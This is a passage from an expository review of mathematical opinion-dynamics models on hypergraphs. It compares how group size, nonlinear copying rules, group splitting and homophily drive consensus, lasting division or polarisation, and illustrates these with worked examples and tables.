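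A division can also last when someone keeps switching opinion. Suppose Ana and Ben hold yes, Dan and Eva hold no, and T is anything above one half. Chloe switches to no whenever she consults the chat and back to yes whenever she consults the reading group. The other four never change, because each has an ally in their group, so at most half of the other members disagree with them. Chloe therefore never spreads an opinion from one group to the other. Under proportional copying, Dan would copy Chloe half the time when he consulted the chat while she held yes, and all five would eventually agree.

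Fixed groups can also hold a population together. In the adaptive voter model in Steinmeyer, Mölter and Kuehn's *Phase transitions for polyadic epidemic and voter models with multiscale groups* (2024), the population does not fragment if it contains enough large groups whose members cannot cut ties with one another.

### The group-driven voter model

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Competition between group interactions and nonlinearity in voter dynamics on hypergraphs*, interpret the power as the number of people an agent consults. In their group-driven voter model, an agent picks a group of size s, consults q random members other than itself, and switches only if they all disagree with it. If it can consult the same person more than once, its chance of switching is φ^q. The squared rule therefore describes someone who asks for two opinions and changes their mind only if both differ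 from their own.

With q = 1, consensus from an even split takes N ln 2 updates per agent, whatever the group size s. With q of 2 or more, the time grows only in proportion to ln N, because opinion drifts steadily towards the majority instead of moving purely by chance. For q = 2, the time is roughly 2(s − 1)/(s − 2) × ln N. In the community of a million people who reconsider once a day, groups of three would reach consensus in about 55 days with q = 2, compared with about 1,900 years with q = 1.

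The larger side also becomes much more likely to win. If 55% of 1,000 agents start with yes, proportional copying gives yes a 55% chance of taking over the population. With q = 2 and groups of three, Kim and colleagues' formula puts that chance at about 97%.

Their formulas for large populations give these consensus times, as multiples of ln N:

| People consulted (q) | Groups of 3 | Groups of 5 | One group of everybody |
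|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 29 |

Kim and colleagues describe this pattern as a competition between group size and nonlinearity, by which they mean q. When an agent in a group of three consults two people, half the time it asks the same person twice, which is the same as copying that person. This happens less often in larger groups, so they reach consensus faster. But when an agent consults ten people in a large group, they seldom all agree, so it seldom switches. For most group sizes, consensus is therefore fastest with an intermediate number of consultations. In groups of three, more consultations always speed up consensus, because there are only two people to ask.

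In another version, the agent switches only if every other member of its group disagrees with it. One member who agrees is enough to prevent a switch, much as one outlier prevents a compromise under the range rule. When the population is evenly split, an agent faces unanimous opposition in a quarter of updates in groups of three, but in only one in 512 in groups of ten. Consensus takes about 2 ln N in groups of three or four and 17 ln N in groups of ten.

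Kim and colleagues conclude that the group effect "cannot arise in dyadic networks" (networks of pairs), but their supplement makes this doubtful. If the agent has to consult q different people, consensus takes the same time for every group size above q, and the same time as in an older model without groups, where anyone can consult anyone. Group size matters in the main version because small groups lead to repeat consultations, and in the unanimity version because it sets how many people have to disagree.

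A bigger obstacle to applying these times to real communities is that the calculations draw a new group from the whole population at every update, so no group lasts long enough to develop its own majority. The unanimity rule therefore reaches consensus quickly here, although it can keep the fixed reading group and chat in disagreement for ever.

### When each community has its own majority

The squared rule can also preserve a division for a long time if people mostly talk within their own community. Suppose a very large population consists of two equal communities, one mostly yes and the other mostly no. At each update an agent consults a large group from its own community with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε a large group that draws equally on both. Let a be the share of each community that holds its local majority opinion. Under the squared rule, a changes at the rate

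(2a − 1) × [(1 − ε)a(1 − a) − ε/4].

The first term in the square brackets comes from discussions within a community, which strengthen the local majority, and the second comes from mixed discussions, which weaken it. If a tenth of discussions are mixed, the two terms balance when a is about 0.97, so one community stays about 97% yes and the other about 97% no. A slight overall lead for either opinion disappears as long as fewer than a third of discussions are mixed. Above a third, the lead grows until both communities hold the same opinion.

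Under proportional copying, discussions within a community have no average effect, so any share of mixed discussions, however small, gradually gives both communities the same balance of opinions. The squared rule brings a well-mixed population to consensus within weeks but can maintain two camps in a sorted one. In a finite population, random fluctuations must eventually end the division, but they have to overcome the drift that maintains it.

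### Whether pairs could do the same work

Llabrés and colleagues prove that a model in which agents copy one contact at a time can reproduce these group models exactly, provided that f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. Each agent has a weight for each contact, which is the probability that the agent copies that contact.

In proportional copying, an agent splits its weight equally among its groups, then splits each group's share equally among the other members. Chloe gives each of her four contacts a weight of 1/4. Someone who belongs to a pair and a group of five gives 1/2 to their partner in the pair and 1/8 to each of the other four people in the larger group. These weights never change. In simulations on random hypergraphs, the ordinary voter model, which weights all of an agent's contacts equally, produced the same amount of disagreement and the same consensus times as proportional copying.

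For any other power, the weights depend on what people currently think. Consider an agent under the squared rule whose only group contains one opponent and three allies. It switches with probability 1/16, so the opponent's weight is 1/16 and each ally's is 5/16. If two of the allies change their minds, the agent switches with probability 9/16, which gives each of the three opponents a weight of 3/16. The original opponent becomes three times as influential, although neither that person nor the agent has changed opinion. The group effect therefore remains in the weights after the mapping.

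Arenas, Battiston and Gabrielli (2026) argue in *When higher-order interactions matter* that such a reduction can leave the model as a whole no simpler, because calculating the weights still requires knowing who is in each group and what they think. Conversely, Lacasa (2026) shows in *On the equivalence between nonlinear graph-based dynamics and linear dynamics* that a nonlinear rule on an ordinary network can be rewritten as a linear rule on a richer structure of groups, though an exact version often needs infinitely many groups.

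Peixoto raised the broader objection that agents on an ordinary network can respond to all their neighbours jointly, as they have long done in threshold models. In *Graphs are maximally expressive for higher-order interactions*, Peixoto, Peel and colleagues (2026) argue that a hypergraph only adds a restriction, because all the members of a group must take part in the same interaction. If it matters which group a tie belongs to, a modeller can sort the ties into layers, one per group if necessary.

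They also show that abrupt transitions, which other researchers had attributed to group interactions, occur on networks with no closed groups. The averaged equations that researchers often use for hypergraphs apply equally well to such networks. A sudden swing of opinion in an online community would therefore show at most that people respond to several others at once, not that they respond to them as a group. Arenas and colleagues, who defend hypergraphs, accept that an abrupt transition alone is not evidence for them.

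Moutuou (2026), in *Graphs as focal interaction systems in higher-order dynamics*, replies that a network with suitable rules can reproduce the behaviour of a group model without recording which groups produced it. That missing information matters if a moderator steps in, because closing a joint discussion among three people cuts all their ties, whereas closing one of three private conversations between pairs of them leaves the other two open. Someone who has only the network of ties cannot predict which will happen.

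Moutuou also distinguishes interactions centred on one *focal* agent, which responds to the people around it, from events that belong to the group as a whole. The exact mapping covers only the focal kind. Llabrés and colleagues acknowledge that a model in which one agent changes at a time cannot exactly reproduce one in which a whole group changes at once. Suppose a group of four, with two members at yes and two at no, adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen member. The group always becomes unanimous, and each member has a one in two chance of ending at yes. If each member instead tossed a coin to choose an opinion, that chance would be the same, but the group would be unanimous only one time in eight.

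Under proportional copying in a well-mixed population, updating whole groups at once changes little except the speed. Kim and colleagues find that consensus among N people then takes 2N ln 2/[s(s − 1)] for groups of size s, so groups of five reach it ten times as fast as pairs. Llabrés and colleagues note that when the copying probability follows a power other than one, group updating is no longer equivalent to pairwise updating, even for the population as a whole. These results don't refute Peixoto and colleagues, because a modeller can represent each group as an extra node in a network and let it coordinate its members. But whether people change their minds one by one or together is an empirical question, which modellers can't settle by choosing a notation.

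### What a record of groups leaves out

Lucas, Gallo and colleagues, in *Reducibility of higher-order networks from dynamics*, test when modelling real data requires groups larger than pairs. They simulate diffusion, the gradual spread of a quantity through the groups, and find the group size beyond which adding larger groups isn't worth the extra complexity. Scores run from 0, when all group sizes are needed, to 1, when pairs are enough. Among the 60 datasets, those of face-to-face contacts scored between 0 and 0.67, and all those of email and coauthorship scored 0. For the conference with 403 participants, groups of up to six were enough.

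However, the test provides little evidence about majorities, because its diffusion is linear, like proportional copying, and acts through weighted ties between pairs. A score of 0 therefore means that large groups affect the pattern of contact, but it does not show whether people in those groups give extra weight to the majority.

To predict whether a community will divide, researchers need to know the copying rule as well as the groups, and they can learn the rule only by observing when people switch opinions. The most useful comparison is between people who disagree with one of the four others in their group and people who disagree with three. If three opponents change a person's mind three times as often as one does, people copy proportionally. If they do so nine times as often, people follow the squared rule. If a single opponent never changes anyone's mind, there may be a threshold.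 Conversations between two people can't distinguish these rules, because they all make the same prediction for pairs. In the example of two communities with a tenth of their discussions mixed, a ratio of three would suggest that opinions will gradually blend, and a ratio of nine would suggest two lasting camps.

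## Groups that split, lose members and re-form

An agent in a fixed group can only keep its opinion or yield to the others. Members of a forum or a group chat can also leave, and if they tend to leave people who disagree with them, homophily shapes which groups they belong to. Leaving means replacing one tie in a pairwise model, but in a group model the modeller has to decide how much disagreement makes people leave, whether they leave alone or together, and what sort of group they join next. Depending on these decisions, the same starting opinions can lead to consensus or to two camps with no contact.

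### Breaking a tie, breaking a group

Horstmeyer and Kuehn (2019), in *An adaptive voter model on simplicial complexes*, added groups of three to the adaptive voter model. In a simplicial complex, every part of a group also counts as a group, so three people who talk together also have a tie between each pair. Each step works as follows:

1. Pick a tie at random. If its two agents agree, do nothing.
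2. With probability p, one of the two replaces the tie with one to somebody who shares its opinion. Any group of three that contained the old tie breaks up.
3. Otherwise, somebody changes their mind. If the tie belongs to a group of three, then with probability q the group's majority converts its lone dissenter. In all other cases, one of the two agents copies the other.

Agents therefore replace ties and never choose a group directly. When a group breaks up, the model forms a new one from three other agents who are all tied to one another, so the number of groups stays constant as long as such triangles remain.

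The probability q represents peer pressure. Suppose Ana and Ben hold the opinion yes and Chloe holds no, so that two of the group's three ties connect people who disagree. If the majority converts Chloe, both disagreements disappear. If instead one of Ana and Chloe copies the other, half the time Chloe copies Ana, which also removes both disagreements. The other half of the time Ana copies Chloe, and two disagreements remain because Ben now disagrees with both of them. A majority decision therefore removes two disagreements within the group, while copying between Ana and Chloe removes one on average.

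Peer pressure speeds up both possible outcomes, consensus and a split. When agents seldom replace ties, peer pressure widens any lead one opinion has. If 60% of agents hold the opinion "yes", random groups with two yeses and one no are 1.5 times as common as groups with two noes and one yes, so majority decisions convert more agents to yes than to no. In simulations with 500 agents and an average of eight ties each, Horstmeyer and Kuehn found this drift at every level of peer pressure they tried, and no drift without peer pressure. When agents replace ties often, the ties between the two sides run out before either opinion can build a lead, and peer pressure makes them run out sooner. The population then splits at rates of tie replacement that would otherwise have allowed consensus.

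The groups often disappear first, because over a wide range of settings agents break up triangles faster than they form new ones, until none are left to replace the lost groups. Horstmeyer and Kuehn stopped most of their measurements at that point, because peer pressure weakens from then on. The minority in a group of three is also always one person, so the model cannot represent the difference between a lone dissenter and a large faction.

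### Small minorities convert, large ones leave

In *Fragmentation from group interactions* (Papanikolaou, Lambiotte and Vaccario, 2023), the size of a group's minority determines whether its members may change their opinion or leave the group. At each step, the model picks a group at random. If the minority's share of the group is at most γ, a number between 0 and 0.5, each minority member adopts the majority opinion with a probability proportional to the majority's share. If the minority is larger, the group splits. The majority stays, and the minority moves together to a randomly chosen group in which most members share its opinion. Groups of two follow the ordinary adaptive voter model.

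In a group of ten with three dissenters, the minority share is 0.3. If γ is 0.35, the dissenters stay and face persuasion. If the probability of switching equals the majority's share, each dissenter switches with probability 0.7. All three switch at the same meeting 34% of the time, and none switch 3% of the time. If only one or two switch, the rest face a larger majority when the group next meets, so the group is heading for unanimity.

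With γ at 0.25, the same group splits into seven and three, and nobody changes their mind. The split can still lead to conversions in the group that the three join. Suppose that group had seven members who agree with the newcomers and three who don't. Its minority share was also 0.3, so it was about to split too. The newcomers lower that share to 3 in 13, or 0.23, which is below γ, so the three dissenters now face persuasion instead.

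Most of the simulations had 100 agents in groups of ten, with opinions evenly divided at the start. High values of γ led to consensus and low values to lasting division. Consensus was also more common when agents belonged to more groups. An agent with one or two groups may lose contact with the other side after a single split, whereas one with many groups still meets the other side elsewhere and can carry the more popular opinion from group to group. (Starnini and colleagues report both effects the wrong way round in their review.)

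The result for hyperdegree is hard to extend to larger communities. In a population of 100, an agent in ten random groups of ten shares a group with about 60% of the others. In a community of 100,000, the same agent would meet at most 90 people. The simulations cannot separate the benefit of belonging to many groups from the benefit of meeting most of the population, which an agent in a large online community cannot do.

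### Partial division and endless switching

In the pairwise adaptive voter model, raising the rate at which agents replace ties moves the population directly from consensus to a split that preserves the starting balance of opinions. The 2023 model also has states in between, which Papanikolaou and colleagues call bands. As γ rises, the final balance stays constant over a range of values, then jumps to a new level.

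The jumps occur because a minority in a group of ten can only have one to five members. Raising γ from 0.31 to 0.39 has no effect on these groups, but raising it from 0.29 to 0.31 makes minorities of three stay instead of leaving. The table shows the effect in a large population where 55% of agents start with yes, everyone belongs to one random group of ten, and members of breakaway minorities interact only with each other.

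| γ | Largest minority that stays | Groups that persuade a minority | Final share of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1 | 2% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 12% | 56% |
| 0.35 | 3 | 37% | 59% |
| 0.45 | 4 | 76% | 62% |

Even with γ at 0.5, when no group ever splits, only 62% of groups would become unanimous for yes. The other 38% would become unanimous for no because, by chance, they began with a majority for no or resolved a tie that way. Persuasion can bring each group to agreement, but the whole population can agree only if groups overlap. In the simulations, the bands were clearest when agents belonged to about two groups each. When agents belonged to an average of 10 or 100 groups, the bands shrank to a narrow range of γ and the model behaved much like the pairwise one.

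Some populations never settle. A lone dissenter makes up 0.33 of either of Chloe's groups. With γ at 0.35, Chloe therefore keeps switching between the views of her reading group and her neighbourhood chat, as she does in fixed groups under a threshold rule. With γ at 0.25, the first group she disagrees with splits, she stays with the people who agree with her, and the five end up in two unanimous groups without anyone changing their mind. Papanikolaou and colleagues found endless cycles at intermediate values of γ, where persuasion happens often enough to restart old disagreements but too rarely to end them. They stopped each run after 7,000 steps, so a long average time to settle partly reflects runs that would never have settled.

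They also simulated larger populations of 500, some in groups of 32. These numbers are still small, and all the starting groups in each run were the same size. The authors expect mixed group sizes to add more bands without changing much else, but did not test this.

### Splits that leave no trace

An earlier model by some of the same researchers always ended in consensus. Papanikolaou, Vaccario and colleagues (2022), in *Consensus from group interactions*, used the same threshold γ, but both sides of a split group joined other groups, not only the minority. More importantly, the 2022 simulations drew a new group from the whole population at every step, so dissenters who had just left a group could meet the same opponents again at the next step.

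A split in this model therefore uses up a step without separating anyone. As long as both opinions survive, some later group will contain either a disagreeing pair or a minority small enough to persuade, so the process ends only when everyone agrees. When the threshold γ is low, consensus takes longer because more meetings end in splits.

Unlike the pairwise voter model, the 2022 model amplifies an opinion's initial lead. The effect is stronger when the average group is larger, because a large random group more often has the same majority as the population. In small populations, the initial minority opinion can still win by chance.

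The 2022 and 2023 results are compatible because leaving a group can divide a population only if those who leave stay apart for a while. A platform that reshuffled its discussion groups for every topic would resemble the earlier model, while one whose users settled into groups would resemble the later one.

### Members who leave one at a time

In *Polyadic Opinion Formation*, Golovin, Mölter and Kuehn (2023) combined each of two rules for persuasion with each of two rules for joining, so the effect of each can be seen. Whenever a group with mixed opinions becomes active, one of its members leaves with probability p. Otherwise, the whole group adopts one opinion.

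Under majority voting, the group adopts the opinion that most members hold and tosses a coin if they tie. Under proportional voting, it adopts the opinion of one randomly chosen member, so a lone dissenter in a group of three wins a third of the time. A member who leaves joins either a single agent or an existing group. In the like-minded version, everyone there must share the newcomer's opinion, while in the random version their opinions don't matter. The member who leaves is also chosen at random, so a group of four with one dissenter loses somebody from the majority three times out of four.

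The simulations had 10,000 agents, each starting in four groups on average, and no group could exceed four members. In one unit of time, each mixed group acted once on average. When 75% of agents started with one opinion and p was 0.5, majority voting eliminated every mixed group after about 30 units of time with like-minded joining and about 50 with random joining. Under proportional voting, many groups were still mixed when the majority-voting simulations had none left. The balance of opinions changed only by chance, as in the ordinary voter model, and the two sides stayed in contact for a long time.

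The outcome of majority voting depends on p, the rate at which people leave. From an even start, the population quickly splits into separate communities if p is above a threshold, while all or most of it quickly adopts one opinion if p is below. Golovin and colleagues describe this threshold as low, and they chose p = 0.1 to show what happens below it. Under proportional voting the threshold is close to 1, so they still saw a lasting mixture at p = 0.7. The same rate of leaving can therefore separate a population that follows majorities but barely sort one that copies proportionally.

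The difference is striking because the two voting rules are identical for pairs, which made up 12,000 of the 17,250 starting groups. A likely explanation is that proportional voting keeps creating new disagreements. When a lone dissenter wins over two others, those two carry the new opinion into their other groups, which may have been unanimous until then. Under majority voting, an opinion never spreads from a group in which it is outnumbered, so mixed groups die out sooner and a few departures are enough to cut the last links between people with different opinions.

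This fits the result under the squared rule, where local majorities can maintain two camps if people mostly talk within their own community. The difference is that the agents here sort themselves by leaving, whereas the modeller had to sort that population in advance.

### Splitting by opinion, merging without regard to it

In all these models an agent holds one of two opinions, so a faction that leaves takes its full disagreement with it. Agostinelli and colleagues let groups compromise on a scale from 0 to 1 before their members part. Every time step has two phases:

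1. **Agree or split.** Apply the range rule to each group in random order. If a group fails, pick one of its members at random and form a subgroup from everyone within the confidence bound of that member. Repeat with a member who does not yet belong to a subgroup, until nobody is left over.
2. **Merge.** Each subgroup seeks another group with probability 1 divided by its size, so a person left alone always looks for company and a subgroup of four does so a quarter of the time. It picks its target at random, with a preference for small combined groups, and without any knowledge of the opinions there.

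Suppose four agents at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 share a group, and the bound is 0.35. They cannot agree, because their opinions span 0.8, which exceeds the bound. If the split begins with the agent at 0.1, that agent forms a subgroup with the one at 0.3. If the agent at 0.5 is picked next, it forms a second subgroup with the one at 0.3, since an agent can belong to more than one subgroup. The agent at 0.9 ends up alone.

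The first pair now agrees on 0.2. The second pair then has a gap of 0.3, which is within the bound, so it agrees on 0.35. If the pairs keep meeting and don't merge with other groups, all three agents approach 0.3, their original average. Splitting isolates the agent at 0.9 but lets the other three agree.

If the split instead begins with the agent at 0.3, the subgroup also contains the agents at 0.1 and 0.5. Those two are 0.4 apart, so the subgroup fails the same test at its next meeting and has to split again.

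Agostinelli and colleagues started with random groups of two, four or six agents, with each agent belonging to ten groups on average. Populations ranged from 500 to 5,000 agents, with opinions spread evenly over the scale. They averaged 20 runs for each combination of settings and examined how the population's final state changed as they raised the bound.

With a low bound, they found no fragmented phase, meaning a state where no cluster holds a substantial share of a large population. The population still divides into several clusters, so it would count as fragmented in the usual sense. At a bound of 0.1, for instance, the large clusters sit about 0.2 apart, with a few small ones between them. But the population no longer scatters into the tiny clusters that fixed groups produce, because people with similar opinions who started in different groups can now find each other. Agents also belong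 to fewer groups. Their typical hyperdegree falls from ten to about five, as they drop out of groups in which they agree with nobody.

When groups start with four members, the population changes abruptly from two camps to consensus between bounds of 0.3 and 0.4. Large fixed groups make this change more gradual. At 0.3, two camps each hold nearly half the population. At 0.4, almost everyone agrees on an opinion near the middle, but some agents who started near 0 or 1 remain isolated in small groups of their own. At 0.6, everyone agrees. Consensus at 0.4 takes longer to form than the two camps at 0.3.

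Larger starting groups widen the range of bounds that leads to two camps, probably because their members more often separate before moderates can draw their opinions closer. Other features of the starting groups mattered little. Groups of mixed sizes, and groups recorded by sensors at a conference, produced much the same results as random groups of four. Groups grew and shrank during the runs until most were small and a few were large, whatever their starting size.

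The freedom to replace ties has a different effect when agents interact in pairs. In *Consensus formation on coevolving networks* (2008), replacing ties also removed the scattering at low tolerance, but it raised the tolerance needed for consensus. *An Adaptive Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics on Networks* (2021), in which agents prefer like-minded replacements, likewise found that replacing ties made consensus harder to reach. When a disagreeing pair parts, it loses a possible future compromise and gains nothing in return, whereas a disagreeing group may contain people who could have agreed if another member had not been there.

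### Leaving, joining and persuading

The freedom to leave has the clearest effect on whether a population comes apart. Steinmeyer and colleagues isolate it by letting agents replace ties at random, except ties to people with whom they share a group. If the population is evenly split, it breaks up only when the probability of replacing a tie exceeds

1 / [1 + Q / (2(k − 1))],

where k is the average number of ties and Q is the share of ties that lie outside every group. With four ties per person, the threshold is 86% if groups protect no ties, 92% if they protect half and 98% if they protect nine tenths.

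Protecting that many ties takes a very large number of small groups, because the model assigns people to groups without regard to whom they know. In a population of 1,000, it would take about 7,700 groups of ten, or 77 groups per person, to protect half of all ties. Seventy groups of 100 would protect as many. Families and circles of friends should be far more efficient, since their members already have ties to one another.

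*A new adaptive two-layer model for opinion spread in hypergraphs* (Backhausz, Csiszár and colleagues, 2025) gives each of 1,000 agents a household they cannot leave and a workplace they can. Agents who leave move to a workplace where most people share their opinion. The population usually separates into two unanimous halves, with no household divided between them, when leaving is common and persuasion is weak, but it stays connected and reaches consensus when leaving is rare and persuasion is strong.

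In another version, agents react only when their side is outnumbered. Workplaces then become unanimous, but households can stay mixed because the model counts the household twice as heavily as the workplace. Someone who agrees with everyone at work and with one other person in a household of five has a weighted average of 60% support, and does not react. Without that ally at home, support drops to 47%, and the person may give way. The population therefore looks completely divided to a researcher who observes workplaces, but fairly mixed to one who observes households.

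Backhausz and colleagues also make the opposite assumption from Papanikolaou and colleagues about who leaves. Their agents become more likely to leave as their side shrinks, so a lone dissenter in a workplace of ten is the most likely to leave. In Papanikolaou and colleagues' 2023 model, a lone dissenter never leaves a group of ten unless γ is below 0.1, and only large minorities leave. Placing a few dissenters in every group would therefore tend to convert them in the 2023 model but drive them out in Backhausz and colleagues' model. Comparing how often small and large minorities leave real groups would show which assumption is closer to the truth. The answer might also depend on which opinion the minority holds, since Backhausz and colleagues cite research in which conservatives were more likely than liberals to leave a workplace whose majority disagreed with them. Both models treat the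 two opinions alike.

The rule for joining a group mostly affects how suddenly the population splits and how evenly. In simulations by Golovin and colleagues, when people joined like-minded groups, the outcome changed suddenly from one opinion to two equal communities as departures became more common. When people joined groups at random, the minority opinion's final share grew gradually. The rule for forming new ties has related effects in pairwise models. Basu and Sly proved that both opinions very probably keep a substantial share of the population when new ties are random. According to *The Evolving Voter Model on Thick Graphs* (2015), the threshold for a split depends on the starting balance of opinions when new ties are random, but not when people form ties with the like-minded.

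Two camps can form, however, even when people do not seek out like-minded groups. In Agostinelli and colleagues' model, subgroups merge with other groups without any information about them, but camps still form because badly matched groups split again and well-matched ones last. A recommender that suggests more varied groups affects which ones people join, but it may not keep them together if they can still leave at the first serious disagreement.

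Golovin and colleagues found the contrast between a quick ending and a long-lived mixture with both joining rules, so persuasion accounts for it. Persuasion also accounts for the effect of starting group size in the model with compromise, because that effect disappears under the variance rule even though agents can split and merge just as freely.

Models produce complete separation only if they also assume that people surrounded by agreement never change their minds. *Emergence of echo chambers in a noisy adaptive voter model* (2024) adds occasional random changes of opinion to a pairwise model, and the network then stays connected. It forms communities, each with a majority opinion, some dissenters and ties to the other side. Replacing ties more often sharpens the division, and more frequent random changes weaken it. Real communities that sort themselves by opinion would probably look like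 this, so some contact between two camps is not evidence that people have stopped leaving groups over disagreements.

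## Groups that push their members towards extremes

Agents who only copy or average others' opinions cannot move beyond the range of opinions present at the start. *Consensus Dynamics and Opinion Formation on Hypergraphs* (Neuhäuser, Lambiotte and Schaub, 2021) shows that nonlinear averaging in groups can shift a population's average opinion, but only within that range.

Experiments on group polarisation suggest that discussion can make people's existing views more extreme. For instance, jurors who start out fairly sure of a defendant's guilt may finish very sure. *Social polarization promoted by sparse higher-order interactions* (Pérez-Martínez, Lamata-Otín and colleagues, 2025) builds this effect into a model with groups.

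The 2025 model takes its main idea from *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks* (Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2019), in which agents on the same side of an issue reinforce one another. Those agents keep choosing new contacts and prefer similar ones. *Polarized opinion states in static networks driven by limited information horizons* (Pérez-Martínez, Bauzá Mingueza and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to fixed networks where agents interact in pairs and homophily affects only which contacts they listen to. The 2025 model adds groups to these networks.

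### Decay, influence and attention

An opinion x is negative if the agent is against a proposal and positive if it is in favour, and its distance from 0 is the agent's strength of conviction. With pairs and groups of three, x changes at the rate

−x + P × (weighted average of tanh(y) over the agent's contacts) + G × (weighted average of tanh(m) over its groups).

Here y is a contact's opinion, m is the average opinion of the other two members of a group, and P and G are the strengths of pairwise and group influence.

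The term −x pulls every opinion back towards neutral, so an agent that nobody influenced would lose 63% of its conviction in one unit of time.

The function tanh converts an opinion into a push between −1 and 1. An opinion of 0.5 gives a push of 0.46, 1 gives 0.76 and 3 gives 0.995, so extra conviction beyond about 3 adds almost nothing. Baumann and colleagues chose tanh because influence then always points to the influencer's own side and grows with conviction up to a cap, which they say experiments support.

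The two social terms add up to the agent's target, and x changes at a rate equal to that target minus x, so the agent always moves towards it.

The weights represent attention. An agent adds up the distances between its own opinion and those of a group's other members, and the group's weight is proportional to that sum raised to the power −β. A small constant prevents division by zero. The homophily parameter β sets how quickly attention falls with disagreement. The weights of an agent's groups add up to 1, so an agent that joins more groups divides the same total influence among them.

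Suppose an agent at 4 belongs to two groups. The others in one are at 4 and 2, and the others in the second are at −4 and −2. The summed distances are 2 and 14. If all influence comes from groups and G is 20, the result depends on β as follows:

| β | Weight of the friendlier group | Weight of the opposing group | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 14.9 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 19.1 |

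With β at 1, the agent's opinion moves towards 14.9, although nobody it listens to is beyond 4. If its friends stayed where they were, it would stop at about 7.7, because it would give them less weight as it moved away from them. But it also pushes its friends outwards, so they can all become extreme together.

The direction of the push depends on which side of neutral the others are on, even if the agent is already more extreme than they are. An agent at 15 whose only group averages 3 would move down to 3 under an averaging rule, but in this model it moves up to 19.9. The model therefore makes a strong assumption that moderates make a radical ally more radical. A conversation between a radical and a milder ally would test this assumption.

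### Where a united population ends up

Suppose everybody holds the same opinion x. Every contact and every group then exerts the same push, tanh(x), and the weights make no difference because they add up to 1. If Λ = P + G is the total influence, opinions stop changing when

x = Λ tanh(x).

Zero is always a solution. For positive x, tanh(x) is smaller than x, so there is no other solution if Λ is 1 or less, and every population that agrees drifts back to neutral. If Λ is above 1, neutrality is unstable. Near zero, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so a small shared leaning at first grows at a rate of about (Λ − 1)x. It keeps growing until it reaches the other solution, which is 0.55 for Λ = 1.1, 1.9 for Λ = 2 and practically 20 for Λ = 20. That solution is the most extreme opinion any agent can hold in the long run.

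Pérez-Martínez and colleagues set Λ at 20 for their main simulations and drew the starting opinions at random between −20 and 20. The agents already cover the whole possible range at the start, and 85% of them begin above 3 or below −3, where their push is close to its cap. The runs therefore show whether both sides survive, but they don't show moderates turning into extremists.

With influence this strong, the model is close to a weighted vote. For the pairwise version, Pérez-Martínez and colleagues derive that an agent's opinion settles at about Λ(1 − 2a) on its own side, where a is the share of its attention that goes to opponents. The opinion settles at 16 if the agent gives opponents 10% of its attention, and at 10 if it gives them 25%.

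### Two camps in a network of pairs

In an example with two equal camps at 20 and −20, everyone is in contact with everyone. One agent drifts from 20 to 16, which puts it 4 from its allies and 36 from its opponents. With β at 1, it gives opponents 10% of its attention, so its target is exactly 16 and it stays there. With β at 2, opponents get about 1%, the target is 19.5, and the agent returns to its camp. With β at 0.5, opponents get 25%, the target is 10, and the agent drifts further from its camp.

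The two camps are therefore stable only if β is above 1. Below that, one side eventually absorbs the other.

This calculation assumes that every agent hears the whole population. In sparse networks, the camps can also survive below β = 1 because some agents happen to have hardly any opponents among their contacts. In Pérez-Martínez and colleagues' simulations of about 10,000 agents with four contacts each, polarisation sometimes appeared even at β = 0, when agents pay equal attention to everybody, but it quickly became rarer as the number of contacts rose. It also appeared without homophily among agents with ten contacts each if most of those contacts were neighbours on a ring, so that connected agents shared many contacts.

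Intermediate homophily can support more polarisation than stronger homophily. In the sparse networks, where each agent had ten contacts, polarisation was more common at β of about 0.4 or 0.5 than just below 1. When homophily is weaker, agents are influenced by both sides and settle at milder opinions. These mild agents are close enough in opinion to a wavering agent on their side to keep influencing it, which stops it from switching. As β rises towards 1, mild opinions disappear and wavering agents lose this influence.

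### What a few groups add

To add groups, Pérez-Martínez and colleagues built a network of 1,899 agents who each had about ten pairwise contacts and belonged to about three groups of three. Any two members of a group were also in contact as a pair. They varied the share of total influence that came from groups, from none to all, and ran 100 simulations for each combination of this share and β.

An agent's isolation is measured by its cross-cutting exposure, the share of its groups whose other members lean, on average, against it. For example, an agent at 5 might belong to three groups, in which the others hold opinions of 20 and −15, −3 and 1, and 6 and 8. The averages are 2.5, −1 and 7, so only the second group counts as cross-cutting and the exposure is one third. The agent meets an opponent in two of its three groups, but the measure does not count the one at −15 because the ally at 20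 outweighs them.

When opinions are random, half of all groups lean against any given agent. The chance that none of an agent's groups leans against it is one in 8 if it belongs to three groups, one in 128 if it belongs to seven and one in 32,768 if it belongs to fifteen. When agents belong to three groups on average, roughly one in six belongs to only one, and for half of those agents the group leans their way. So when agents belong to few groups, many on both sides have no group leaning against them, and two camps can form around these agents.

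A little group influence made polarisation more common when homophily (β) was fairly strong. As the groups' share of influence rose from zero to about 20%, the β needed for every run to end polarised fell below 1. It then rose as the share increased further, and was near 1 again at about 50%. At a β of about 0.4, however, polarisation was common when pairs supplied all the influence, faded when pairs and groups supplied half each, and returned when groups supplied all of it.

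Pérez-Martínez and colleagues attribute the first pattern to weak groups shifting opinions without changing anybody's side. Suppose an agent gives 60% of its pairwise attention to its own side, while all its groups lean the other way. If groups supply a tenth of the influence, P is 18 and G is 2. The pairs alone would put the agent at 18 × 0.2, or 3.6, and the groups reduce this to 1.6, so the agent becomes milder but stays on its side. If groups supply half of the influence, P and G are both 10. The pairs then contribute 2 and the groups subtract 10, so the agent moves towards −8, on the other side.

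Weak groups that agree with an agent push it further from the other camp, and weak groups that oppose it create the milder allies who keep wavering agents from switching camps. Both effects help the camps survive. When groups and pairwise contacts have equal influence, opposition from either can make an agent switch camps. When all influence comes from groups, an agent's ten pairwise contacts no longer matter, and most agents again depend on a few mostly friendly sources. Opinions then gather tightly at the two extremes, whereas with pairs alone they spread widely over both sides.

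The effect also depends on whether groups bring in new people. In a supplement to the preprint of the 2025 paper, Pérez-Martínez and colleagues compared networks in which all, half or none of the pairs within groups were also pairwise contacts. Polarisation was most common when all of them were. In that case, an agent in three groups of three already listens to the six other members. With no overlap, those six are new, so the agent listens to about sixteen people instead of ten. On this account, a recommender that forms discussion groups from existing friends would do more to preserve a division than one that forms them from strangers.

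### Exposure and attention

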